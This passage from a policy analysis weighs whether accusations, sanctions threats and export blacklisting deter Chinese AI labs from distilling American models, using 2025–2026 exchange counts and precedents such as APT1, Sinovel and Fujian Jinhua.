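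If the lab stopped copying because another way of improving its models had become the better choice, the effort to deter model extraction would have succeeded. Sun's argument is much stronger against the hope that ending distillation will hold back Chinese AI as a whole.

A penalty that works by cutting off American technology has a serious weakness as a deterrent, because it loses force as labs learn to do without that technology. Suppose a listing would cost a lab $500 million today, and the lab could gain $100 million from a copying campaign that costs $5 million and has a 95% chance of being detected. The threat of listing deters the lab only if it expects at least a 20% chance of being listed once detected. If the lab moves enough of its work to Chinese chips to halve the damage, the required chance rises to 40%.

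Threats to cut off chips will keep losing force only as long as labs can train competitive models on Chinese chips. Sun acknowledges this limit but thinks labs haven't reached it. Until they do, repeated threats give them a reason to prepare for an actual cutoff.

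## What accused labs did after public accusations and sanctions threats

Between early 2025 and September 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese labs of distillation at least six times. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions in one of these accusations, in July 2026. The published counts of exchanges went up afterwards, whereas the labs should have copied less if exposure or a threat were enough to deter them. The labs' own choices are only one possible reason for the increase.

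### The accusations in order

| When | Who spoke | Accusation or threat | What the labs faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek had distilled its models | An investigation by OpenAI and Microsoft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, with similar complaints from OpenAI and Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run campaigns against Claude | Account bans |
| April 2026 | The White House | A memo on distillation, NSTM-4 | No penalty |
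| June 2026 | Anthropic | A letter attributing 29 million exchanges to Alibaba | No government penalty |
| July 2026 | The White House science adviser and the Treasury Secretary | Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, and sanctions might follow | No sanctions |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI, and separately Anthropic | Eight companies between them | More bans, and advice to American developers |

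A company can accuse a lab and close its accounts, but only a government can do much more. NSTM-4 showed in April that the White House was paying attention to distillation, but six months later, Zhou found that the executive branch still hadn't issued a comprehensive policy on it.

On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States might impose sanctions over what he called IP theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). His department already has the power to freeze a company's assets.

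In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what these companies were doing. An accusation from these agencies carries more weight than one from any company. Anthropic's report the same month named the same companies except StepFun, and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The advisory gave the six labs no new reason to fear a penalty. The agencies recommended three immediate actions, all for American AI companies: detect suspicious traffic, subtly alter the answers to it, and share intelligence with each other. Agencies normally respond this way to a new kind of hacking, where the victims can do more about it than the police can.

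The advisory could still help a government that wanted to punish the accused labs. Officials need "specific and articulable facts" to put a lab on the Entity List, and the agencies listed the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had copied and the skills they were after. The DeepSeek list has the problem with dates described earlier, but the agencies presumably hold better evidence than they published. After September, uncertainty about who was responsible became a less convincing explanation for doing nothing.

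### How much the labs copied before and after

Anthropic is the only developer to have published counts for the same labs at two times. Its February disclosure didn't give the length of each campaign, so nobody outside the company can turn those counts into daily rates. Its September report usually gave the length, but where it gave only months, the table divides the count by all 92 days from May to July, so the daily rate is a minimum.

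| Lab | February disclosure | September report | Period of the later count | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | At least 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | At least 1.6 million |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
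| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek clearly sped up. Even if it had sent all 150,000 exchanges in its February total on a single day, its daily rate in July would have been almost six times higher.

Moonshot's increase is less certain. At 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have needed about two weeks to collect the 3.4 million that Anthropic reported in February. If the earlier campaign was that short, Moonshot may have continued at the same rate for longer. But Anthropic described a "later phase" of that campaign that used a different method, which suggests the campaign lasted more than two weeks.

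There is no second count for MiniMax, and Anthropic doesn't say when MiniMax set up its disguised proxy service. If that happened after February, MiniMax may have responded to exposure by hiding better. A company that can't be embarrassed has less reason to hide, though it would still want to avoid bans.

The two figures for Alibaba overlap. Anthropic's June letter covered April to June, and its September report covered May to July, so adding 29 million to 151 million would count some exchanges twice. If both counts were complete, the total for the four months was between 151 million and 180 million.

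The two counts differ by at least 122 million exchanges. If the letter's count was complete, those exchanges would all have to fall after the period it covered. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so 122 million would take about 41 days at that rate. They would fit only if the letter's count stopped by June 20 and Alibaba then ran at its peak every day until the end of July. It's more likely that Anthropic later found exchanges from May and June that it had missed, or hadn't yet linked to Alibaba, when it wrote the letter.

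### Other reasons for the rise

Part of the increase from 29 million to 151 million therefore probably reflects Anthropic getting better at detecting Alibaba's activity. The same could be true of the other labs. Anthropic says it strengthened its classifiers, the programs that pick out suspicious requests, around the release of Fable 5 in June, which was between the February and July counts.

Better detection can't easily explain all of the increase. DeepSeek's later count is about 80 times its earlier one. If DeepSeek sent the same number of exchanges both times, Anthropic caught only about 1.2% of them the first time, even if it caught all of them the second. For Moonshot, whose count rose almost sevenfold, the same assumptions give about 15%. A detection rate of 15% is believable for traffic spread over many kinds of account, but 1.2% is much harder to believe, particularly as Anthropic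 had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

The agencies' advisory supports the idea that Anthropic was missing some labs entirely. It dates Alibaba's copying of Claude models to late 2025, but Anthropic didn't name Alibaba in February. A lab that first appears in the record in June may have been copying for months.

Claude also improved over this period. Alibaba targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Zhipu targeted Opus 4.8. Better answers make copying more valuable, so a lab might copy more even if exposure had made it somewhat more cautious.

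Labs also had new uses for exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' requests to Claude, so their counts grew with their customers' activity. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day, roughly an eighth of its minimum daily rate of exchanges. Coding agents also add to the total because they send a request at every step. If a typical task took 50 steps, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would be about 240,000 tasks.

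The accusations may have had some effect under any of these explanations. DeepSeek, for example, might have copied twice as much if Anthropic had kept quiet. But DeepSeek and Moonshot were both running large campaigns a few months after they were named, so naming them did not stop them.

A fairer test of whether public accusations deter copying would compare the labs Anthropic named in February with labs it didn't. If accusations deter copying, it should have grown more slowly at the named labs than at the others. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Anthropic hasn't published February figures for Alibaba, Zhipu or Xiaomi. Anthropic may not have those figures if it hadn't yet identified the three labs' campaigns.

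Punishing one offender can also discourage others, which criminologists call general deterrence. Exposure doesn't seem to have had that effect either. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, Alibaba's and MiniMax's to late 2025, and StepFun's to late 2025 and early 2026, all after OpenAI accused DeepSeek. Anthropic named three labs in February and has since caught seven. Some of them may have started before anyone noticed, but nothing suggests that the first accusations kept the rest away.

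### After the July threat

Anthropic's exchange counts provide almost no evidence of how the labs responded to Bessent's threat. Its September report covers misuse that it disrupted up to August, but the counts for distillation all end by the close of July. The figures for Alibaba and Moonshot include at most ten days after July 21. DeepSeek's 14 days might fall before the threat, after it, or on both sides.

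Daily counts would be a useful test of the sanctions threat, because a lab can change course quickly. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so a lab that feared sanctions could have stopped just as fast. If Anthropic published daily totals for the three weeks on either side of July 21, a sudden drop at several labs would be good evidence that the threat worked. Steady totals would suggest that the labs ignored it or expected a long delay before any sanctions.

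Anthropic next reported figures in October, when it said distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data than before. The fall came after the threat and the advisory, but also after preserved thinking and other new defences, which Anthropic credits for it. A lab that has given up sends fewer requests, while one blocked by defences may send as many as ever, or more as it looks for a way through. Anthropic reported how much data the labs got but not how often they tried, so its figures fit either explanation. The defences are the better guess, given the size and timing of the fall.

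Reports from November also suggest that defences against distillation helped delay a model from Z.ai. Two people familiar with the company's plans told Reuters that it had meant to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One of them blamed the delay partly on these defences, according to The Business Times. Neither is reported as mentioning fear of sanctions. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on one it already had.

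### Zhipu, a lab already under penalty

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Among the labs that Anthropic and the agencies accuse, its case is the closest thing to a test of how a real penalty affects a lab's behavior. The listing may not have deterred it. About 17 months later, Zhipu sent more than 3 million exchanges to Claude in ten days, and the agencies say it had copied billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

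The Commerce Department listed Zhipu for helping to modernise China's military, so one reading is that the listing had nothing to do with copying. Zhipu had no reason to think that it would get off the list by not copying Claude, or that it would have stayed off by never copying OpenAI. On this reading, Zhipu's case shows only that penalties for one kind of conduct don't deter another.

Adding Zhipu to the Entity List may have made copying more attractive to it. Once listed, Zhipu had little left to lose from the list, and American chips were harder for it to buy, which gave it more reason to look for shortcuts. If so, listing a lab for distillation might deter other labs from copying while encouraging the listed lab to copy more.

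The volumes support the second reading only weakly. If a listed lab has less to lose, it should copy more than unlisted labs do. Zhipu, the listed lab, sent 200,000 exchanges a day, which was fewer than Moonshot and less than a quarter as many as DeepSeek. Alibaba sent at least eight times as many as Zhipu. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in size and in what they wanted from Claude, but the labs that still had a listing to fear copied at least as much as Zhipu.

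The case is also a poor test because the penalty was mild. Z.ai's source told Reuters that the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. The rule can only delay Z.ai if it was using American chips abroad, or planned to, 22 months after the government had supposedly cut off its access. In the meantime, Z.ai had joined the Hong Kong stock exchange and designed a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Other labs would reasonably conclude that they could survive being blacklisted too. The earlier examples set the penalty, $F$, at $500 million, but Z.ai's experience suggests that a blacklisting like this one may cost much less.

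Nobody has yet tried a listing that a lab could escape by ending its campaigns. Zhipu can't tell us how one would work.

### Penalties up to December 2026

No lab appears to have received a government penalty for distillation by early December 2026. Zhou found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. The US government took two steps in November that hurt accused companies, but both were over chips.

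The first was the licensing rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on November 19. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing.

Four days later the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List. Six were Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its affiliates. The seventh was Apex Enterprise Solutions, which *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. American officials said the companies might divert AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Megaspeed's reply that it did "lawful business".

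The listing may have hurt Alibaba beyond the loss of a subsidiary. Another listed company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. But the listing doesn't cover the parent company or its Qwen laboratory, and Alibaba would have faced the same action even if it had never sent a request to Claude.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly such penalties can arrive. American authorities opened their investigation in 2024 and listed the companies more than a year and a half later. A lab on Moonshot's usual schedule would release three new models in that time. If each model earned money from copied data, the lab might have spent that money before any penalty arrived.

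These steps are evidence that Washington sometimes acts. The government was willing to annoy Beijing over chips, announcing the computing rule in the same week as a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and listing an Alibaba subsidiary just after the summit. One likely reason is that diverting chips breaks an existing export rule, so officials don't have to settle first whether a model's answers count as stolen property. Labs could conclude that they would be punished for smuggling chips but would face only complaints for copying models.

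The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. If the developers copy less in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the government or the companies caused the change.

### Why labs could doubt the threat

Earlier sections used $q$ for the chance that a penalty follows detection. In practice, $q$ is the chance that officials decide a lab deserves a penalty multiplied by the chance that political leaders let them impose it. The two are unusually easy to distinguish in DeepSeek's case.

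In 2025, a committee drawn from several departments approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Approval usually leads to a listing, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026, citing Reuters, that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

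Qi Qian (2026), in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, cites a Reuters source who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. In the same Reuters account, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the department had added nothing to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years.

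The committee's approval probably does little to discourage copying, even though DeepSeek could still be listed. The case for the listing rested on national security, and a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services. If Washington postpones the listing for as long as relations with China stay calm, and goes ahead on the already approved case if they break down, sending another 12 million exchanges to Claude would not affect whether DeepSeek is listed.

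Relations between the US and China have stayed fairly calm, and both governments have worked to keep them that way. Trump and Xi agreed in late September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That was only weeks after the agencies' advisory. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January. The talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions.

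A government with that much at stake will hesitate to sanction a Chinese technology company. To preserve the truce, it has already suspended the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed firms until November 2026. This suggests to a lab that any penalty might be lifted as part of a deal the lab did not negotiate.

Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the three meetings. If they are right, Beijing has less reason to restrain its labs in exchange for American goodwill. But the truce may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as tests of it. A lab that expects the truce to fail has more reason to take the threat of sanctions seriously.

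The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), so China could still answer US sanctions by restricting its exports of them. American businesses that build on Chinese open models would also object to sanctions, as would some suppliers. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the day after Bessent's threat, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the panic over Chinese AI backwards. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so his view is hardly neutral, but a lab deciding how seriously to take Bessent would notice that a very influential American company opposed him.

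Chip sales have a mixed effect on deterrence. Licensing Nvidia's H200 for Chinese buyers in the year of the accusations made Washington look unserious about the accusations. But a lab that depends on American chips could be threatened with losing access to them, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that it greatly feared losing overseas computing. A threat to remove that access because of copying might have worked on Moonshot. The November rule restricts access whether or not a lab copies, so most of that leverage is gone. The Commerce Department could recover some of it by granting chip licences only to labs that end their copying campaigns.

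### What labs learn from each empty accusation

Threats can wear out. A simple way to see this is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If an event has happened $k$ times in $n$ opportunities, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With no record, it gives 50%. Suppose a lab treats each public accusation as an opportunity for Washington to impose a penalty. Suppose also that the lab would make $90 million by copying, and that the penalty is $500 million and the detection rate 95%, as before.

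| Accusations so far | Penalties so far | Estimated chance of a penalty next time | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | $238 million |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | $95 million |
| 4 | 0 | 17% | $79 million |
| 6 | 0 | 12.5% | $59 million |
| 7 | 1 | 22% | $106 million |

The lab in this example starts copying after the fourth accusation that leads to nothing. After six, the number in the table of accusations above, the expected penalty is only about two-thirds of its profit from copying. A real lab would also consider who made each accusation, since OpenAI couldn't have imposed sanctions in 2025. The rule ignores that, and its 50% starting estimate is generous.

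The last row is more hopeful for Washington, because one real penalty would make copying unprofitable again, even after six accusations that brought no penalty. Washington would have to state clearly that the penalty was for distillation. The Alibaba subsidiary's listing in November doesn't count, because labs learned from it about enforcement on chips.

### Beijing's position

At talks in Chengdu in July, the month of Bessent's threat, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official quoted by AsiaOne, and China's internet regulator didn't respond to questions about it.

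The Chinese offer is narrower than it sounds. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers can be a trade secret even under American law, so Beijing could accept the principle and never find a case that fits. American negotiators might do better to talk about stolen payment cards and logins, because China could agree that card fraud is a crime without accepting that a model's answers are property.

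China also objects to the penalties themselves. When Reuters reported in June that the DeepSeek listing was on hold, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who called the delay "a positive signal". After Bessent's threat, China Daily, another state newspaper, ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

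The American agencies say Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, particularly for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to copy American models. A lab could take this encouragement as a sign that Beijing would support it against foreign sanctions, which would lower both the penalty it expects and the embarrassment of being named.

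The Chinese government has its own reasons to dislike some of what the labs did. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent it material from a municipal police force, a state-owned enterprise and a user with probable military ties. A Chinese regulator might care far more about that than about Anthropic's terms of service. Unlike the US government, it could punish the labs easily, but no public record shows that it has.

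### Replies from the companies and the cost to their reputations

The labs have said little. Alibaba didn't respond when Reuters asked about research papers in which its staff described training Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions about its delayed model. Lawyers normally advise companies that might face sanctions to stay silent, so the labs' silence doesn't show that the accusations were true or that the labs were unworried.

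In the earlier worked example, a lab that developers name 95% of the time would stop copying only if being named cost it about $95 million. Damage to its reputation could in principle cost that much. At least five of the accused companies are publicly traded: Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

But share prices are a poor way to detect such a loss. For a company worth $10 billion, a cost of $95 million is less than 1% of its value, and shares in young technology companies often move by 3% or more in a day for no obvious reason. An accusation could therefore cost a lab enough to deter it without visibly affecting its share price. The effect would be even smaller for Alibaba, which is many times larger. A 10% fall on the day of an accusation would suggest a real loss, but none of the published accounts of the accusations reports one.

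Lost customers would be better evidence that the accusations hurt the labs. Zhou lists procurement bans among the ways the United States is restricting Chinese models, so the labs have lost some chances to sell to public bodies. But those bans may have more to do with security concerns than with distillation.

Private customers have a more personal reason to leave, which is concern for their own data. Anthropic says many of the user conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed into Claude came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Xiaomi's included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. A business may object to Moonshot passing its files to another company without asking, even if it doesn't care whether Kimi learned from Claude. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left after September, but the routing services could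 work this out from the models their users choose each week.

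## Comparable cases of detected theft with and without punishment

There is no penalty for distillation to study, so evidence on punishment has to come from other kinds of theft. In three well-documented cases, investigators traced the suspected theft of American companies' secrets to a particular Chinese organisation. The consequences ranged from an angry denial in one case to a $6 billion factory left idle in another. Unlike these cases, a study of corruption in Brazil has a control group, because the government chose which towns to audit by lottery.

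### The army hackers in Shanghai

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly identified a Chinese army unit that had spent years hacking foreign companies. Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, linked the group, which Mandiant called APT1, to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army and counted 141 victims since 2006. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage*, Mandiant traced the hacking to a Shanghai neighbourhood, and the unit had taken hundreds of terabytes of data. The gain to Chinese companies is unknown because the volume of data can't be converted into a dollar value.

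The report's attribution was at least as specific as anything developers have published about distillation, but it led to no penalty for more than a year. China's foreign ministry called the report groundless. Within months, Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying made it harder for the US government to press the complaint.

The US government began to act in May 2014, when prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against another country's personnel. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people who carried out serious cyberattacks. That September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit, newspapers reported that the US was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and Obama told business leaders that his measures would show the United States was more than "mildly upset". On September 25 the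 two presidents promised that their governments would not hack companies for commercial secrets or knowingly help anyone else do so.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main evidence on how the hackers responded. FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, examined 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on American organisations' networks. The number of active break-ins began to fall in mid-2014. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the drop at 90% in two years.

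The timing doesn't favour exposure as the direct cause of the decline. FireEye's monthly count starts in the same month as Mandiant's report, so it couldn't show an immediate drop. But the long decline began about sixteen months later, close to the indictments and more than a year before the agreement. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued at the time that FireEye's report didn't prove the agreement was working (Segal 2016, *Cyber Week in Review*).

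The officers were in China, so the charges were unlikely to make them fear prison. The indictment may have mattered more as a sign that the US government was now willing to damage relations with China over commercial hacking. FireEye thinks the public reports probably gave the government the political support it needed to confront China. If so, naming the unit would have raised $q$, the chance of a penalty in the earlier notation, without being much of a penalty itself.

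Chinese politics may instead explain the decline. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which could include officers hacking for a friendly company. The timing partly supports this explanation. Xi's anti-corruption drive was under way by January 2013, and he took charge of a new internet security body in February 2014, so either could have contributed. The major military reorganisation came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline.

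The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, mostly through its own customers and investigations. After someone published details of one group's favourite hacking tool in late 2014, the group built replacements, some designed to avoid detection, and kept hacking. Another group seems to have stopped attacking American organisations but went on to break into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third, which targeted chemical companies, did not change its behaviour.

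MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes Obama administration officials who saw the decline in attacks as vindication. Some comparisons exaggerated the decline. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compared the 13 groups that FireEye saw breaking into companies after September 2015 with the 60 to 70 it had tracked in 2013. But the count of 13 covers only nine months and only companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

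The theft also continued. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government was still behind hacking aimed at American companies' commercial secrets. That December, prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Some of the hacking may have moved from the army to the ministry, where more careful hackers were harder to catch.

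A credible threat of sanctions probably contributed to a real but incomplete fall in Chinese hacking. This is an encouraging precedent for sanctions on AI labs, but the cases differ in an important way. Unit 61398 took orders from the government that Washington was threatening, so Xi could tell it to stop. He could order private labs to stop too, but Beijing would first have to accept that distillation is theft, and in July 2026 its officials defended it as a standard technique. Obama also used a summit to get a promise about hacking. The 2026 summits produced tariff cuts and a channel on AI safety but, as far as the published accounts show, no promise about distillation.

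### A theft that cost Sinovel $60 million

AMSC, an American company, used to supply Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, with the software that regulates the flow of electricity from its turbines to the grid. In 2011 Sinovel recruited the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On March 7 he secretly downloaded the software's source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

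Sinovel then put software compiled from the stolen code into turbines in Massachusetts, where investigators could examine it, and the turbines' American builders helped the investigators. Even so, prosecutors took two years to bring charges, a jury did not convict until January 2018, and the judge passed sentence that July, more than seven years after the theft. The sums below come from the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

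| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Goods and services Sinovel had agreed to buy from AMSC | Over $800 million |
| AMSC's loss, as the court found | Over $550 million |
| Sinovel's payment to AMSC | $57.5 million |
| Sinovel's payment to other victims | $850,000 |
| Criminal fine | $1.5 million |

Sinovel therefore paid about $60 million, or 11% of AMSC's loss. AMSC also had to cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

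Sinovel's gain differs from both the loss and the $800 million it had agreed to pay, since that money would have bought it goods. But if stealing the software saved Sinovel even an eighth of the $800 million, it gained $100 million. Delay also reduced the value of the penalty. For a company that could earn 8% a year, $60 million due in seven years is worth about $35 million today. On these terms, a thief that knew it would be caught and convicted would still have had a good reason to steal.

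The settlement also softened the penalty by giving Sinovel a licence to use some of AMSC's intellectual property in one type of turbine (AMSC, 2018), so part of the $57.5 million was in effect a late licence fee. The two companies signed three days before the sentencing, which suggests that the American conviction gave AMSC some leverage over a company in China. AMSC reported that Sinovel paid the final instalment in December.

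The tiny fine was the maximum available. Federal law sometimes allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss, but since a 2012 Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors have generally had to prove that gain or loss to a jury. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* reported that the judge determined the loss at a hearing after the trial. That may be why he couldn't impose a larger fine. A prosecutor seeking a large fine for distillation would have even more difficulty proving the amount, since even researchers can't agree on how much the answers collected from a model are worth.

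The charges did change Sinovel's behaviour in one respect. Prosecutors said it "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid prosecution, abandoning some maintenance work there. Sinovel lost the American market, but leaving also meant it had less for an American court to seize.

In most ways, Sinovel was easier to prosecute than a lab that distills another company's model would be. It had been a legitimate customer, it took a file, and it installed the resulting software in the United States. A distilled model contains no stolen code. Prosecutors have also had more success with people they can arrest. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* describes the conviction of an employee who took confidential AI technology, but a lab can distill a model without an insider's help.

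### Fujian Jinhua and its suppliers

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, planned to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. It designed its chips with UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. In December 2017 the American memory maker Micron sued both companies, claiming that UMC had hired away engineers from Micron's Taiwan operations who took about 900 files with them. Jinhua and UMC denied the claim and sued Micron in China. In July 2018 a court in Fujian barred two Micron subsidiaries from selling certain memory products there, according to Lawfare.

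Jinhua's possible gain was very large. In a 2019 speech, President Trump valued Micron's designs at up to $8.7 billion, though this is the accuser's upper limit and not an estimate of what Jinhua could have earned from them.

On October 30, 2018 the Commerce Department put the chipmaker Jinhua on the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences for exports to the company. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that staff from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, left Jinhua's factory in Jinjiang the same day. Two other American suppliers recalled their engineers, and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuit patterns, left within days. Jinhua had been making 5,000 usable wafers a month and preparing to make 60,000, and the plot for its second factory stood empty.

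UMC suspended its work for Jinhua the day after the listing. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent were back in Taiwan, and people close to the companies told BusinessDay that Jinhua would run out of imported materials and stop production by March. Sinovel's victim waited more than seven years for its money, but Washington imposed a far heavier penalty on Jinhua less than a year after Micron sued, and that penalty brought the factory to a halt about five months later.

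Jinhua hasn't properly recovered. In 2022, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu) suggested that it was converting its plant to make other chips for Huawei. *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* (Wübbeke, 2026) says that sanctions, patent and trade-secret disputes, and poor access to foreign partners largely halted its development. It isn't clear whether the original restrictions still apply, since *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* (Han) describes Jinhua as having "recently emerged from US sanctions".

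Jinhua's Chinese rival CXMT provides a rough comparison. In 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and CXMT, which then had a different name, to be forced out of the business. Washington listed Jinhua but not CXMT, even after officials approved CXMT for listing in 2025. *CXMT's record IPO and Apple talks collide with US curbs* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT is now China's leading DRAM maker and is expanding after a record share sale. The two companies differed in other ways, including their partners, so the listing may not explain the whole gap, but CXMT's success makes it hard to argue that Jinhua would have failed anyway.

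In the criminal case, UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million, but a federal judge acquitted Jinhua of every charge in February 2024. The written order gives no reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Micron and Jinhua had already settled their own dispute.

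So Jinhua lost its main business over a theft that the government couldn't prove in court. The Commerce Department's formal grounds were national security, not theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) says only that Jinhua posed a significant risk of acting against American security interests. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) adds that Jinhua's output, given its "likely U.S.-origin technology", could ruin the American companies that supply memory for military systems.

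That low standard of proof makes it easier to list an AI lab quickly, but it can weaken deterrence. A lab that thinks the US government might list it for becoming too successful, whether or not it copied anything, has less to gain from not copying.

According to the 2018 rule, a majority of the departments on the committee can add a company to the list, but they must agree unanimously to remove it. A single department could therefore keep a lab on the list even if the lab ended its campaigns in return for relief. To offer labs a way off the list, a government would need a different rule or some binding commitment.

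The Jinhua case is better evidence that a listing can disable a company than that it deters others. A factory without engineers or materials can't use a stolen design even if its owners still want to, which criminologists call incapacitation. An American official told BusinessDay that the naming and the indictments were working and might deter others. His best evidence was that Taiwanese engineers had come to fear the legal risk of working for Jinhua. Their fear supports Khawam's proposal to penalize individuals, but nobody has shown that other Chinese companies stole less because of Jinhua's punishment.

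The penalty also hurt the United States. Applied Materials gave investors a weak forecast partly because it had been counting on sales to Jinhua. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization and later barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, which the Daily Journal calls retaliation for the case. Washington still imposed the penalty, though earlier that year it had eased a similar ban on the telecoms company ZTE after Xi appealed to Trump. Jinhua's managers expected similar relief but didn't get it. A lab that relies on Beijing to get a listing lifted could be making the same mistake.

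### Could a listing stop an AI lab?

A chip factory and an AI lab both need American technology, but they use it differently.

| | Fujian Jinhua in 2018 | A leading Chinese AI lab in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main foreign input | Machines, mostly from three American makers | Nvidia chips that it buys or rents |
| Use after a cutoff | Short, because the plant needed imported materials and visiting engineers | Long, because installed chips keep running without Nvidia's help |
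| Chinese substitutes | Some equipment, but no ready replacement for ASML's machines | Chips from Huawei and others, in limited supply |
| Warning before the penalty | Little | Public threats since July 2026 |

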